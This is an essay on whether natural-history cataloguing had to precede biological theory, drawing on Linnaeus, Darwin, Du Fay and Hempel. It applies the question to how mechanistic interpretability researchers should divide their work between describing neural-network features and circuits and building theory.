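# Did Descriptive Natural History Have to Come Before Biological Theory, and What Follows for Interpretability Research?

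## The claim that cataloguing must come before theory

The stage claim is that a science must go through a period of collecting, describing and naming before it can have good theory. The usual example is biology. Naturalists spent centuries gathering plants and animals and sorting them into groups, work known as natural history, before Darwin explained how the groups arose. Here, a catalogue is an organised set of descriptions of many individual items, made for later consultation, and a theory is a general account that explains many described facts and predicts new ones.

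Some researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks, the systems behind image recognition and chatbots, compare their work to early natural history or early anatomy. If the comparison is sound and cataloguing must come before theory, they should spend the coming years describing what they find and leave general laws for later. If either is false, some of their effort should go into theory now. According to *Interpretability Through Two Lenses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a core of the field is forming around an approach inspired by biology, and the alternatives deserve more recognition. One alternative is the physics-style theory of learning that Simon and colleagues propose in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), Hu, Jiang and colleagues see attention moving from what researchers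 can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation.

### What is inside a neural network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each label the photograph could have, such as "car" or "dog". Between the two sit layers of neurons, and each neuron does a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and replaces a negative total by zero:

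$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

Other networks use other functions in place of the maximum, but the idea is the same. For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs, with made-up weights of 3 and 2 and a bias of −4. The first input is 1 if the picture contains wheels and 0 if not, and the second is the same for car windows. Wheels alone give 3 − 4 = −1, so the output is 0. Windows alone also give an output of 0. Wheels and windows together give 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the neuron "fires", which means only that its output rises above zero. Anyone who knows what the two inputs stand for can work out from the three numbers that the neuron fires only if the picture contains both wheels and windows.

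In a real network nobody picks those numbers. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, the data, and a measure of error, the loss. Then they run a training algorithm. The weights start out random. The algorithm feeds in a batch of examples, computes the loss, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise the loss or lower it. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

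$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. After very many steps, an image network labels photographs well, and a language model, trained on text in much the same way, predicts the next word well.

Training a large language model produces a file of hundreds of billions of weights, as Jeffrey reports in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. The file contains no description of what any neuron is for. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such systems as grown rather than built. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, by his colleagues, reports that a model's strategies for solving problems are inscrutable to its own developers. Researchers can read every weight exactly and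 change any of them, but they still cannot say how the network does most of what it does.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and how they interact.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes a "yellow" neuron in a vision network. It fires for the colour yellow and for the written words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

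A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carries out a computation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the circuit behind a neuron that resembles the made-up one above. In InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, a car-detecting neuron takes input from features in earlier layers and fires when there are windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

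Researchers who want to catalogue features have not yet agreed on what counts as one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activity, the components that a separate tool extracts from that activity, and the nodes of a circuit. Researchers moved away from single neurons partly because some, like the one in *Zoom In* that fires for both cat faces and car fronts, seem to respond to several unrelated things. But in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued that researchers had misread such neurons and that most have one main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted, in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does.

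Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the whole answer. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features and traced which features drove which others. They found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. Because the stand-in only approximates the model, they tested the path in the model itself by suppressing its Texas features and switching on California features identified from a parallel sentence about Oakland. The model then completed the original sentence with "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the middle step in this case, but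 weaker evidence about how the model works in general, since Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try and that the published cases are successes.

### Who makes the comparison with biology

The comparison between interpretability and biology owes much to Olah, whom Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts among the first people to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inside of neural networks. In an informal note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) likens people who look inside networks to the anatomists who did the first dissections. He compares distinctive weight patterns in the later layers to tissues, and parts of a network that specialise in one kind of task to brain regions or, at a stretch, organs. Features and circuits are so numerous that he compares them to tiny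 veins. The field does not yet have all its organising principles or hypotheses, he writes, and so "we're doing early descriptive research like the early anatomists."

Olah mentions natural history in the strict sense, the sorting of many kinds of thing, only in passing. He suggests that a researcher who compares several networks begins to do something like taxonomy and comparative anatomy, and that one who follows a network through training does developmental anatomy. His main comparison is therefore with anatomists who dissect one body to see what it contains, and Linnaeus, who compared thousands of species, is a looser parallel.

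*Zoom In*, a year earlier, had borrowed from biology for a different purpose, to propose a standard of evidence. Olah and colleagues think interpretability lacks what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared view of what to study, by what methods, and how to judge the results. Some researchers want benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others want studies of whether the methods help human users. Olah and colleagues suggest a third standard, that of natural science, in which researchers treat a network as a biologist treats an organism and make falsifiable claims about it. Circuits suit this standard because they are small enough that someone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a claim about a circuit covers far less than a claim about the behaviour of the whole model.

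Their work on curve detectors, neurons that fire for a curved edge at a particular angle, shows the standard in practice. They generated images that make such a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They collected the photographs that excite it most and drew artificial curves at many angles and on many backgrounds. They rotated images until one detector stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started. From the weights, they worked out how the network detects curves, and they checked that the later neurons that use the detectors plausibly need curves. Last, they set weights by hand according to their own understanding, and the hand-made version behaved much like the original. This goes beyond natural history, because collecting the photographs is description, but setting the weights by hand tests a hypothesis about how the detectors work.

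*Zoom In* does not put off theory, since its core is three general claims: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues call the claims speculative and model them on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They think it is worth stating a strong version early, even at the risk of a similar error. The kind of catalogue worth making depends on the third claim. If it holds in its strongest form, they imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that serves for every model, but if it is mostly false, researchers will have to study a few important models one at a time. *Zoom In* recommends an order of work on only one point. Patterns that recur across many circuits may matter more in the long run than any single circuit, but Olah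 and colleagues expect that studying them will go better once researchers understand some circuits well.

A later note by Olah and Jermyn, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, gives the argument, and not just the analogy, for putting description early. They write that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Microscopists, for example, discovered cells decades before anyone could count white blood cells in cancer research. They argue that a single measured number works well for choosing between two or three known hypotheses, but that in a young field nobody knows yet which hypotheses to consider. No nineteenth-century physicist, for instance, could have proposed nuclear reactions to explain the Sun's heat. Researchers in a young field therefore need rich observations, and a precise measurement may track the wrong thing. In Olah and Jermyn's own work,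 a change to a tool for extracting features looked promising by its summary numbers until they inspected the features themselves.

This is a serious argument for looking closely before trusting a metric, but it doesn't show that theory must wait, because a theorist can also propose hypotheses that nobody had listed. One of their examples is also more complicated than they suggest. They write that spectral lines became quantitative only with Niels Bohr's insight into electron orbitals, but Johann Balmer had fitted an exact formula to the hydrogen lines in 1885, almost three decades earlier and without a theory of the atom.

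Lindsey and colleagues, including Olah, come closest to claiming that cataloguing must come before theory. They describe interpretability as a field still searching for the right abstractions and expect their case studies to be essential to it, "just as descriptive science has proven essential to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology." This claim covers many breakthroughs, but not all. In the comparison behind their title, they write that the basic principles of evolution are simple but the mechanisms it produces are spectacularly intricate, and that simple training algorithms likewise produce complex mechanisms inside language models. This comparison implies that biologists already have their general theory and must still study the mechanisms, so description would be a permanent part of the science, both before and after theory.

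Olah himself calls his 2021 analogies speculative and non-rigorous, asks readers to take them "with a big grain of salt", and warns that he might not stand by the note if he thought about it more. He rates the links between deep learning and physics as generally stronger than the biological ones he lists. He and Jermyn say explicitly that they do not oppose quantitative research, which they think can work well with qualitative research. None of these texts contains the claim that theory must wait for a finished catalogue, though a reader can easily take that stronger thesis from the image of the early anatomists.

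### The historical cases

To get from the image to the thesis, one needs history to supply the word "must", and the debate draws on three episodes.

Carl Linnaeus classified species in the eighteenth century, and Charles Darwin explained their diversity in the nineteenth. People cite this sequence to show that a catalogue gathers the facts that a theory then explains. The order of events itself is not in doubt. *Beyond the Blueprint* (2026), a paper on Alan Turing's theory of biological form, recounts that taxonomy organized a large influx of specimens, but explaining the origin of their diversity took the ideas of natural selection and evolution.

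The second example is the move from anatomy to physiology. Scholars charted the organs and vessels of the body before others worked out what they do, and this is supposed to show that knowledge of the parts comes before knowledge of how they work.

The third case counts against the claim that cataloguing must come before theory, because theory seems to have come before description in genetics. Gregor Mendel inferred rules of heredity from counts of pea plants with no description of what carried the traits, and physicists who helped found molecular biology reasoned about the gene before anyone knew its structure.

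## Earlier, helpful or required: what the claim says exactly

Judging the stage claim by the three historical episodes requires first deciding what they would have to show. "Cataloguing came first in biology" and "cataloguing must come first" are different claims that are easily confused. The report separates four claims: that description came before theory, that it helped, that theorists required it, and that it was enough to produce the theory by itself. Different evidence would refute each one.

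### Four readings

Suppose a village loses several people a year to poisonous mushrooms, and a mushroom becomes poisonous when it grows on the roots of a yew and takes up the tree's poison. The villagers may keep a catalogue with an entry for every mushroom that anyone has eaten, and at some point somebody may think of the yew theory.

The claim that description came *earlier* is only about dates. It is false if a villager thought of the yew theory after two deaths and her neighbours started the book a year later.

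The claim that description *helped* is about causes. Suppose the villagers had kept the book for fifty years, but the woman who thought of the theory never opened it and got the idea when her goat fell ill under a yew. Description would then have come earlier without helping. Dates alone therefore can't show that a catalogue helped. A historian also needs letters or notebooks in which the theorist uses the catalogue, or proof that the theory depended on facts found nowhere else.

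The stage claim is that theorists *required* description. One village that found the yew theory without a book would refute it, even if a hundred others used books. The first village's records cannot prove it, however detailed, because they cannot show what would have happened there without the book. One counterexample does not refute the weaker claim that catalogues usually bring theory sooner, but that claim is about rates, so its defenders need evidence from many villages with books and many without.

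The claim that description was *enough* fails if a village has an excellent book describing its mushrooms but no theory. This could happen if the villagers wrote down each mushroom's colour and smell but not the tree it grew on, or if they wrote down the tree too but no reader noticed the pattern for a century.

If theorists always require description, then it always comes earlier and helps. But coming earlier doesn't show that description helped, and helping doesn't show that it was required. Something can also be required without being enough, as flour is for bread.

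Good records can fall far short of being enough, as a case from medicine shows. *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1966 textbook, retells the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital. In 1844, childbed fever killed 8.2 per cent of the mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division and 2.3 per cent of those in the Second. The gap persisted for the next two years. A commission blamed rough examinations by medical students, who trained only in the First Division. The hospital halved the number of students, and after a brief fall the death rate rose higher than ever. Semmelweis tried keeping the priest and his bell away from the wards, and having women give birth on their sides, but neither made a difference. In 1847, a colleague died with the same symptoms after a student's scalpel pierced his finger during an autopsy. Semmelweis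 concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and he ordered the students to wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In 1848, the death rate in the First Division was 1.27 per cent, slightly below that in the Second.

The figures helped by showing that there was something to explain, and other facts about the two divisions ruled out some bad answers, such as overcrowding, which was worse in the Second. But the commission considered the same problem and reached the wrong answer, and Semmelweis himself needed an accident to find the cause.

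### Finding a theory and getting it accepted

A catalogue may lead someone to think of a theory, or it may help convince other people that the theory is true. A case can be evidence for one kind of help and not the other.

Continental drift supports the second. Grimaldi and Engel (2007) defend descriptive research in *Why Descriptive Science Still Matters*, and one of their examples is the mapping of the sea floor. From 1952 to 1977, Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp charted the ocean floor from depth soundings and revealed the mid-ocean ridges and the rift valleys inside them. Grimaldi and Engel count this among the descriptive evidence for continental drift, but Alfred Wegener had proposed the theory in 1912, so the charts cannot have given him the idea. Wegener did have older descriptions to work from, including records of similar fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, so the case shows only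 that work on one of the most useful catalogues began forty years after the theory.

The mushroom book can illustrate the reverse. Three entries record deaths after people ate mushrooms picked under the same yew, which suggests to a reader that mushrooms growing under yews are poisonous. But three deaths might be chance, and her neighbours stay unconvinced until she feeds pigs the same kind of mushroom from under yews and from under oaks. The book helped her find the theory but did little to establish it.

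If catalogues mainly help people think of theories, researchers have a reason to compile them first, but if catalogues mainly help to establish theories, researchers may do better to propose a theory early and then compile a catalogue to test it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for cataloguing neural networks first runs as follows.

1. In biology, catalogues came before theory.
2. The catalogues supplied what the theory needed.
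3. No other route led, or could have led, to the theory.
4. Researchers can make a useful catalogue before they have a theory to say what to record.
5. Neural networks resemble organisms in the respects that made cataloguing necessary in biology.

Therefore, interpretability researchers should catalogue first.

Premise 1 is that description came before theory, and premise 2 is that it helped. The word "must" depends on premise 3. If premise 3 is false and the others are true, the argument still supports the weaker conclusion that cataloguing is one good way to start. Only someone who thinks researchers can catalogue now and expect a theory to appear without separate work on it needs to claim that a catalogue is enough.

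The sections on Linnaeus and Darwin and on anatomy and physiology test premises 1 and 2. The section on Mendel and the physicists tests premise 3. The section on sequence and structure databases returns to premise 2 and covers what catalogues do for biologists who already have a theory. The section on whether biology's history applies tests premise 5 by comparing organisms with networks. Premise 4 is partly a practical matter and also an old question in philosophy. Linnaeus's choice of traits and the unstable units in catalogues of neural networks are both relevant to it.

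### Can anyone catalogue without a theory?

Francis Bacon gave the classic case for starting with collection. In his *Novum Organum* (1620), he complained that people leap from a few observations to sweeping principles and then defend the principles against the evidence. He wanted investigators to begin with natural histories, meaning large collections of observations and experiments on subjects such as heat, the winds and the trades, and he appended a list of more than a hundred that he hoped others would write. Bacon wanted this collecting to follow a plan. To study heat, he listed things that are hot, such as the sun's rays, then similar things that are not, such as the moon's rays, then things that are hot to different degrees. A collector who follows this plan has no theory of heat, but he does have a topic and a reason for choosing which things to compare.

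Thomas Kuhn was less hopeful about such collections. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that before a field has a paradigm, all the facts that might bear on it look about equally relevant, so early fact-gathering is close to random and favours whatever facts are easiest to find. He thought Bacon's histories mixed revealing facts with others that were too complex to explain at the time, and left out details that later proved important. For example, he wrote, early histories of electricity almost never mention that bits of chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod then bounce off, because the bounce seemed to be a mechanical effect.

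Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is in this position. Olah and his co-authors think that the field lacks a paradigm. According to elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, the researcher Lee Sharkey disagrees. In his view, the field took over a framework from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things in the world and the technique of switching parts off to see what changes. If Sharkey is right, people who catalogue features already share a view of what to record, so Kuhn's worry about random collecting does not apply to them. They would instead have to worry that a framework made for brains may not suit artificial networks.

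Hempel goes further and argues that collecting without a hypothesis is impossible. He attacks an account of ideal scientific method in which scientists record all the facts, classify them, derive generalisations from them, and then test the generalisations. To avoid bias, they may not use a hypothesis in the first two steps. Hempel replies that the first step would never end, because the facts include the shape and weight of every grain of sand on every beach, and its constantly changing distance from the centre of the moon.

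Investigators cannot simply record the facts relevant to their problem, because the problem alone does not determine which facts are relevant. Hempel argued this in an essay that also dates from 1966, which *Recent Problems of Induction*, a set of lecture notes, goes through step by step. An investigator looking for the cause of lung cancer could record the patients' ages, occupations, diets or taste in music, and she has no basis for choosing among these until she has a hypothesis. Once she guesses that smoking causes the disease, the rates of cancer among smokers and non-smokers become relevant, because they will either fit the guess or count against it. The second step, classifying the facts, has the same problem, since anyone who sorts facts has to decide which similarities matter. There is also no routine for getting from facts to theory. The theory of gravitation, for example, explained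 the regular motions of the planets with concepts that were not used to describe those motions.

This refutes the view that a catalogue can be free of guesses, but it does less damage to premise 4, because a guess that some trait matters is far weaker than a general theory. A doctor with no idea what causes lung cancer would still record age and occupation before taste in music, because age and occupation have mattered in other diseases. By relying on those earlier cases, she could miss an unfamiliar kind of cause. Grimaldi and Engel defend description but agree with Hempel that it is always selective. They think a describer picks out the features that prove significant when he compares a thing with related things, and such comparison does not require an explanation of how the things came to differ.

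Darwin took a harder line than this in a letter to Henry Fawcett in September 1861. Fawcett had told him that July, in *From Henry Fawcett*, that John Stuart Mill thought the reasoning in the *Origin of Species* followed the strict principles of logic. In September, Fawcett defended Darwin's method at a scientific meeting in Manchester, where the naturalist Edwin Lankester, as Darwin understood it, regretted that Darwin had not published the facts alone. Darwin's reply, *To Henry Fawcett*, recalls talk thirty years earlier that geologists should observe and not theorise, and someone's remark that a man might as well go into a gravel-pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours. Darwin thought an observation is useful only if it counts "for or against some view", and he was surprised that anyone could miss this.

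The editors of Darwin's letters give an example that supports him. Hermann Trautschold, a naturalist in Moscow, had known for several years that the Jurassic rocks near the city held many fossils intermediate between species. He did not value the specimens until he read the German translation of the *Origin*, after which he published a paper on them. But he had noticed the intermediate forms without Darwin's help and only lacked a reason to think they mattered. So the example supports the claim that people without a theory will often neglect the most telling part of what they have already seen, which is weaker than Darwin's claim.

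In the postscript, Darwin discussed the other use of description, which is to establish a theory that already exists. The fossil expert Thomas Davidson had promised to consider how brachiopods, a group of shelled sea animals, were related by descent from the earliest times to the present. Darwin wrote that work of this sort would finally settle the fate of the *Origin* "one way or the other".

### Exploring without testing a theory

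The historian Friedrich Steinle has the best reply to Darwin and Hempel. *Entering New Fields* (Steinle 1997) describes what he calls exploratory experiments, which are not driven by a specific theory. Researchers typically turn to them when they lack a theory of their subject, or even settled concepts for describing it. The experimenter varies the conditions one after another and looks for regularities. She needs some idea of which conditions to vary, but she is not testing a theory. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) begins with a remark by the immunologist Ludwik Fleck that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are.

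Charles Du Fay's study of electricity is an example. Electricity then meant the power of some bodies, such as amber or glass, to attract light objects after being rubbed. Since William Gilbert's work of 1600, investigators had been adding to two lists, one of bodies that gain this power and one of bodies that do not. Du Fay reported to the Royal Society in December 1733, in *A Letter from Mons. Du Fay*, that every sort of stone and wood he tried became electric if he warmed it before rubbing it. Some needed much more heat and rubbing than others, and he had to rub boxwood until it almost burned. The bodies that did not become electric were metals, fluids and things that soften with heat. Much of the second list was therefore wrong, because earlier investigators had not warmed or rubbed the bodies enough.

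Du Fay next took up a remark by the English experimenter Stephen Gray that attraction depends on colour. He hung nine silk ribbons of different colours on a line and brought a rubbed glass tube near them. The black ribbon moved first, then the white, and the red last. But the black and white ribbons lost their advantage when he warmed them, and all the ribbons moved equally when he wetted them. When he cast coloured light from a prism onto white gauze, the colours made no difference. He concluded that the dyes, not the colours, were responsible. He was testing a reported regularity, and no theory of what electricity is depended on the result.

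Du Fay then turned to repulsion, the effect that Kuhn found missing from the early histories. His first rule was that an electric body attracts bodies that are not electric and repels them once they have become electric by being near it or touching it. This explained why gold leaf flew to the glass tube and then floated above it. But when he brought a rubbed piece of copal, a resin, towards the floating leaf, he was astonished that the leaf flew to it. He wrote that chance had thrown another principle in his way, that there are two electricities. One belongs to glass, rock crystal and wool, the other to amber, copal, silk and paper. Bodies with the same kind repel each other, and bodies with different kinds attract. Anyone can test which kind a body has by electrifying a silk thread and seeing whether the body attracts or repels it.

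Du Fay did this without a theory of what electricity is, so premise 4 holds in a modest form. Researchers can record useful facts, and even reach a general rule, before they can explain them. Chalmers (2013), in *Science as knowledge derived from the facts of experience*, similarly judges the popular idea that science is derived from facts to be mostly indefensible but not entirely misguided. But Du Fay did start with a question, with results that Gray and Francis Hauksbee had published, and with the concept of an electric body. He also went far beyond collecting by heating, wetting and rubbing bodies, and his most important result came from an intervention that no list of bodies would have suggested.

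His success also shows that a catalogue can leave out information that people later need. The old lists recorded only that glass and amber both attract light objects, so they were of little use once there were two electricities. To sort the bodies into glass-like and amber-like, someone had to test every one again with a silk thread. People who catalogue before they have the right concepts run this risk, and they can reduce it by keeping the specimens, or in the case of neural networks the models, as well as the descriptions.

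Steinle has also studied André-Marie Ampère's and Michael Faraday's work on electromagnetism. He credits their exploratory phase with producing decisive new concepts, yet the two men developed incompatible theories, which is one more reason to doubt that description is ever enough.

### The catalogues that nobody remembers

Every historical argument for cataloguing before theorizing faces a selection problem, because people remember the catalogues that proved useful. Grimaldi and Engel mention Linnaeus's classification, William Smith's geological timescale, Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table and the sea-floor charts, all of which succeeded. This is fair in an essay that defends descriptive work, but a list with no failures can't show how often cataloguing succeeds.

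Suppose that people compile catalogues in 100 fields but not in another 100, and that a century later 10 fields in each group have a good theory. The catalogues made no difference. But a writer who goes through the famous catalogues will find the 10 that came before a good theory and miss the other 90, because nobody reads them any more. He may well conclude that catalogues lead to theories.

Selection bias also makes bold theorists look more successful than they were, because people tend to forget the theories that failed. Before Du Fay, for example, several writers explained electricity by currents of air or by fine matter streaming out of the rubbed body, and few people now remember them.

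This problem affects the four readings to different degrees. Showing that cataloguing raises the odds of a good theory requires counting failures as well as successes, so a handful of famous cases is weak evidence in either direction. The claim that theorists require a catalogue is easier to test, because a single well-documented theory developed without one refutes it, however many other cases people have forgotten. The forgotten catalogues are evidence against the claim that a catalogue is enough. The lists of electric bodies came close to being one of them. They grew for more than a century without yielding a general rule, which Du Fay then found through new experiments.

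### Particulars and laws

The stage claim also assumes that every science is on its way to a general theory. In an 1894 lecture, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband distinguished two aims of inquiry. Nomothetic inquiry looks for laws, such as one formula for all falling bodies. Idiographic inquiry tries to understand what makes one particular thing individual, as a historian does when writing about a single war. The same subject can be studied with either aim, so one person can study a language for its general rules while another studies it as a passing episode in human history. For the historian, a good account of the particular is complete even if no theory follows from it.

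Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply this contrast to interpretability and argue for seeking laws. They compare a researcher who counts and categorises all the features in a model with a biologist who names every species of beetle in an ecosystem but learns nothing about how the beetles evolved or interact. They also rate four approaches by whether they appeal to general principles. Clustering of a network's inputs or activity, sparse autoencoders (tools that split a network's activity into many rarely active components) and circuit analysis all rate poorly. They object that there are often no laws for predicting which circuits a network is likely to contain. Only compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, rate moderately well, and nobody yet knows how to make the method work on much larger models.

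Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not object to starting with cataloguing. They quote a remark that every science starts with someone "just cataloguing rocks", and answer that at some point somebody has to build the theory. Their stronger claim is that fields searching for laws have tended to progress faster. This would bear directly on the order of work, but they give no examples, and the selection problem applies here too. Physicists may also have found laws quickly because their subject has simple ones.

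The beetle comparison fits Windelband's contrast badly. An entry in a catalogue of species is already general, because it covers every member of the species. Windelband counted the classification of organisms as nomothetic, because it describes constant types, and the history of their descent as idiographic. By his standard, a biologist who works out how the beetles evolved has moved towards the particular.

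How interpretability researchers should use a catalogue depends on the kind of question they are asking. If they want to know whether one deployed model contains a dangerous mechanism, a tested account of that mechanism can answer the question without a general law, much as tracing the path from Dallas to Austin explained one completion by one model. Predicting which mechanisms will form in a model that nobody has trained yet requires something general, and a catalogue of existing models helps only as far as the new model resembles them.

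## From Linnaeus's classification to Darwin's theory of evolution

Carl Linnaeus, a Swedish physician and botanist, produced the catalogues that naturalists across Europe came to share. His *Species Plantarum* (1753) lists about 5,900 plant species, and the tenth edition of his *Systema Naturae* (1758) lists a little over 4,000 animal species. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, so the catalogues came before the theory. It is harder to judge whether they helped Darwin or whether he could have done without them, because he drew on several kinds of description and on some sources that had nothing to do with naming species.

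### How Linnaeus sorted plants

Linnaeus gave every species a two-part name. The first word names the genus, a group of similar species, and the second picks out one species within it. Earlier botanists had used descriptive phrases, and Linnaeus wrote these too. *Natural history and information overload* (Müller-Wille and Charmantier, 2012) describes his note on a Mexican nettle, *Urtica foliis integerrimis subrhombeis trinerviis*, meaning a nettle with untoothed, roughly diamond-shaped, three-veined leaves. Linnaeus gave it the short name *Urtica rhombea*. The phrase has to distinguish this nettle from all the others, so it may need changing whenever somebody discovers another nettle with diamond-shaped leaves. A two-word name doesn't have to describe anything, so it can stay the same while the description improves.

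Linnaeus grouped genera into orders and orders into classes, and he assigned plants to these higher groups by counting parts of the flower. According to Uppsala University's *Methodus Plantarum Sexualis*, the number and arrangement of the stamens, which produce pollen, put a plant in one of 24 classes. Its order then depends on the number of pistils, which contain the future seeds, or of styles, the stalks on top of the pistils. For example, a flower with five stamens and two styles belongs to the class Pentandria and the order Digynia. A beginner can find an unfamiliar plant's order by counting, and then has to compare the plant only with the genera in that order instead of with about a thousand.

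The catalogue was also easy to extend. Linnaeus reserved a space on the page for each genus and filled it as reports came in. He later switched to loose sheets and paper slips, which he could reorder. Müller-Wille and Charmantier found that he published early and often, collected corrections from correspondents, and then issued a new edition. *Systema Naturae* grew from eleven large pages in 1735 to nearly 6,300 pages in the edition published after his death. According to *A General View of the Writings of Linnæus*, his catalogue of plant genera grew from 935 entries to 1,336.

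### Artificial and natural groups

Linnaeus classified plants by counting their stamens and styles. Carrots and elms both have five stamens and two styles, so he had to place them in the same order, which he knew was a defect. An artificial classification sorts by one convenient trait, while a natural classification sorts by many traits in the hope of capturing real kinship or kind. Müller-Wille (2013), in *Systems and How Linnaeus Looked at Them in Retrospect*, credits Linnaeus with introducing both terms, and Linnaeus called his own system artificial.

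Linnaeus thought that grouping plants by overall appearance came closer to the order of nature than his artificial system did. But nobody could yet state the grounds for such groups, and he feared that they would be subjective and lead to confusion, as De Meyer explains in *Nature and Taxonomy, Systems of*. He therefore used the artificial system provisionally. He regarded only its classes and orders as artificial, and he believed that genera and species exist in nature, as *I would sooner die than give up* recounts. He also published fragments of a natural arrangement, and in an aphorism that *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* quotes, he called the search for its pieces the "first and last desideratum" of botany.

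Linnaeus went against his own rule in classifying the nettle and the mulberry. Both genera have four stamens, but some of their plants carry male and female flowers together and others carry only one sex. Applied strictly, his system would have split the species of each genus among two or three classes. The 1740 edition of *Systema Naturae* lists the mulberry under three. Linnaeus later put it in a single class next to the nettle, because the two resemble each other in many details of the flower and have similar hairy leaves.

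Linnaeus expected related plants to have similar uses, so this grouping had practical consequences. Sweden spent heavily on imported silk, but mulberries, whose leaves silkworms eat, grew badly in its climate, so he wondered whether silkworms could live on nettles. A dissertation from his circle reported in 1756 that worms fed on nettles spun weaker silk, looked unhealthy and often died. The prediction failed, but it shows that a natural group is a small hypothesis that plants alike in the traits somebody has compared will also be alike in others.

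Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, who ran the royal garden in Paris, thought the whole enterprise of classification was mistaken. In 1749, he accused Linnaeus of making fun of nature by classing the mulberry with the nettle, the elm with the carrot and the rose with the strawberry. More fundamentally, he argued that only individual organisms exist, and that genera, orders and classes exist "in our imagination". If so, comparing more traits wouldn't help, because there is no natural arrangement to find. He later accepted species as real because their members share a line of reproduction, and he crossed donkeys with horses to show that their offspring, mules, are sterile. This breeding test was hard to use in practice. For example, when he tried to cross foxes with dogs, the foxes would not go near them.

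Buffon was right about the elm and the carrot but wrong about two of his other examples. Botanists today put the mulberry and the nettle in the same order, and the rose and the strawberry in the same family. So Linnaeus's artificial system grouped some true relatives together, but it offered no way to tell them from the unrelated plants it also grouped together.

Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, a botanist at the same garden, tried to do better by using many traits. He began with a few families that all botanists already accepted, such as the grasses and the lilies, and checked which traits stay the same throughout each one. The number of leaves inside the seed hardly ever varied within such a family, but the number of stamens sometimes did. Most grasses have three stamens, but sweet vernal grass has two, so Linnaeus had to put it in a different class from the rest. Jussieu gave more weight to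 the constant traits and in 1789 published an arrangement of about 100 families.

The Evolving Thoughts blog post *The strange inversion of natural classification* (2010) takes this work as proof that naturalists can classify without a theory. Jussieu had no explanation for why plants form families, but he had to assume that constant traits reveal more than variable ones, and he got this assumption from groups that botanists had already recognised by eye. This supports the premise that people can make a useful catalogue before they have a theory, provided they are willing to revise their choice of traits.

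### Did the classification hold evolution back?

In a 1965 paper with "Two Thousand Years of Stasis" in its title, the philosopher David Hull argued that classification had been an obstacle. He thought that naturalists from Aristotle to Linnaeus had looked for the essence of each species, a set of traits that every member must have and that nothing else has in full. Triangles have such an essence, and no triangle can turn into a square by small steps, because a figure either has exactly three sides or it doesn't. A naturalist who thinks of lions and tigers in the same way cannot make sense of one species gradually becoming another. According to Hodge (2005), in *Against “Revolution” and “Evolution”*, the biologist Ernst Mayr similarly held that almost nobody before Darwin could believe in evolution because they were essentialists about species, as Plato was.

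Hull relied mainly on what naturalists and philosophers said about definition. The historian Mary Winsor replied in 2003 by looking at how naturalists worked. Linnaeus advised them to choose one individual of a species, describe it as precisely as possible, and compare other individuals with it. They were to do the same with one species in each genus. The matches would never be perfect, and a plant could belong to the group without sharing all the example's traits. Müller-Wille and Charmantier add evidence from Linnaeus's manuscripts, where genera began as headings for storing information. Linnaeus filled in their descriptions as specimens arrived, which he would not have done if he had started from definitions.

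This evidence has not settled what Linnaeus believed. The paper *The essentialism of early modern psychiatric nosology* accepts that his methods were empirical but argues that he was still an essentialist, because he thought that some groups exist in nature, however hard they are to find. Both sides could be right, since he may have believed in essences without using them in his work. But his practice matters more than his beliefs to the question of whether his catalogues delayed the theory of evolution, because later naturalists inherited his descriptions and could ignore his views on definition.

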